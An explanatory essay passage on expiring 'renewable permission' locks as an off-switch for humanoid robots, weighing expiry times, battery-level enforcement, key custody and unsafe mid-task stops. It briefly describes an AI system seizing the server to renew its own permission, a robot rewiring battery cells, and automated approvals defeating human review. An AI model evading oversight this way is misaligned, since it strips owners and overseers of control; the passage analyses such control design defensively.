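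A longer expiry time causes fewer unnecessary stops but lets the robot travel farther before its permission runs out. Suppose the server renews the permission constantly, but the robot's connection drops five times a day for an average of one minute. If the lengths of these gaps follow an exponential distribution, a permission lasting *T* minutes runs out during a gap with probability e^(−*T*). A ten-second permission would cause about four unnecessary stops a day, while a five-minute one would cause about one a month. But a robot walking at 1 meter per second could travel 300 meters before a five-minute permission ran out, compared with 10 meters for a ten-second one. The owner would still need an ordinary emergency stop for anything urgent.

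Chargers could enforce a slower-acting limit by refusing unauthorized machines. Some electric cars and charging stations already identify each other with digital certificates so that drivers can pay automatically. A robot with a tamper-proof identifier could identify itself the same way, and its owner could withdraw permission to charge after a theft or a dangerous fault. But an ordinary power supply with the right voltage and connector doesn't check certificates, so the lock would work better inside the battery. Most large lithium-ion packs already contain electronics that can disconnect the cells. A manufacturer could make those electronics require an unexpired authorization before the pack charged or supplied power.

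Ten charged spare batteries can keep a humanoid robot working for another 40 hours after its charging station loses power. If every pack stopped supplying power once its 12-hour permission expired, the robot could run for at most 12 hours, however many spares it carried. Someone with tools could still open a pack and connect the cells directly, and a capable robot might eventually do so itself.

A similar lock worked against thieves in 2022, when Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. They moved some of it more than 1,000 kilometers to Chechnya, then found that the dealer had remotely locked the combine harvesters, though they could still sell the parts. Locks are less effective against an insider who steals the signing key, or an AI system that gains access to the server and renews its own permission. Requiring a person to approve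 each renewal would prevent the AI system from doing this only if the person checked carefully. A fleet of 1,000 robots with hourly permissions would need 24,000 approvals a day, so the approvals would soon be automated.

Renewable permission also makes honest owners depend on the company that grants it. In December 2024, Embodied told families that Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, would stop working because the company was closing and the robot relied on its online services. A law requiring renewable permission could reduce this risk by having an independent organization hold a second set of keys, although thieves would then have another place to steal them from.

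Stopping a robot mid-task can also be dangerous. It might be lifting a patient, carrying boiling water or standing on a staircase when its permission runs out. It could avoid many such cases by starting a job only if the permission would outlast it, with time to spare. If lifting a patient takes three minutes, a robot with two minutes left should wait for a renewal. An untrustworthy robot might ignore this rule, but the separate circuit would still stop it.

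Even a stop meant to be safe can go wrong if the machine misunderstands its situation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 6 meters while trying to pull over. Staying still would have been safer there, but a car stopped on a railway crossing would need to move. Designers therefore have to test stops during the tasks a robot will perform, including when it is carrying something or a person is underneath it.
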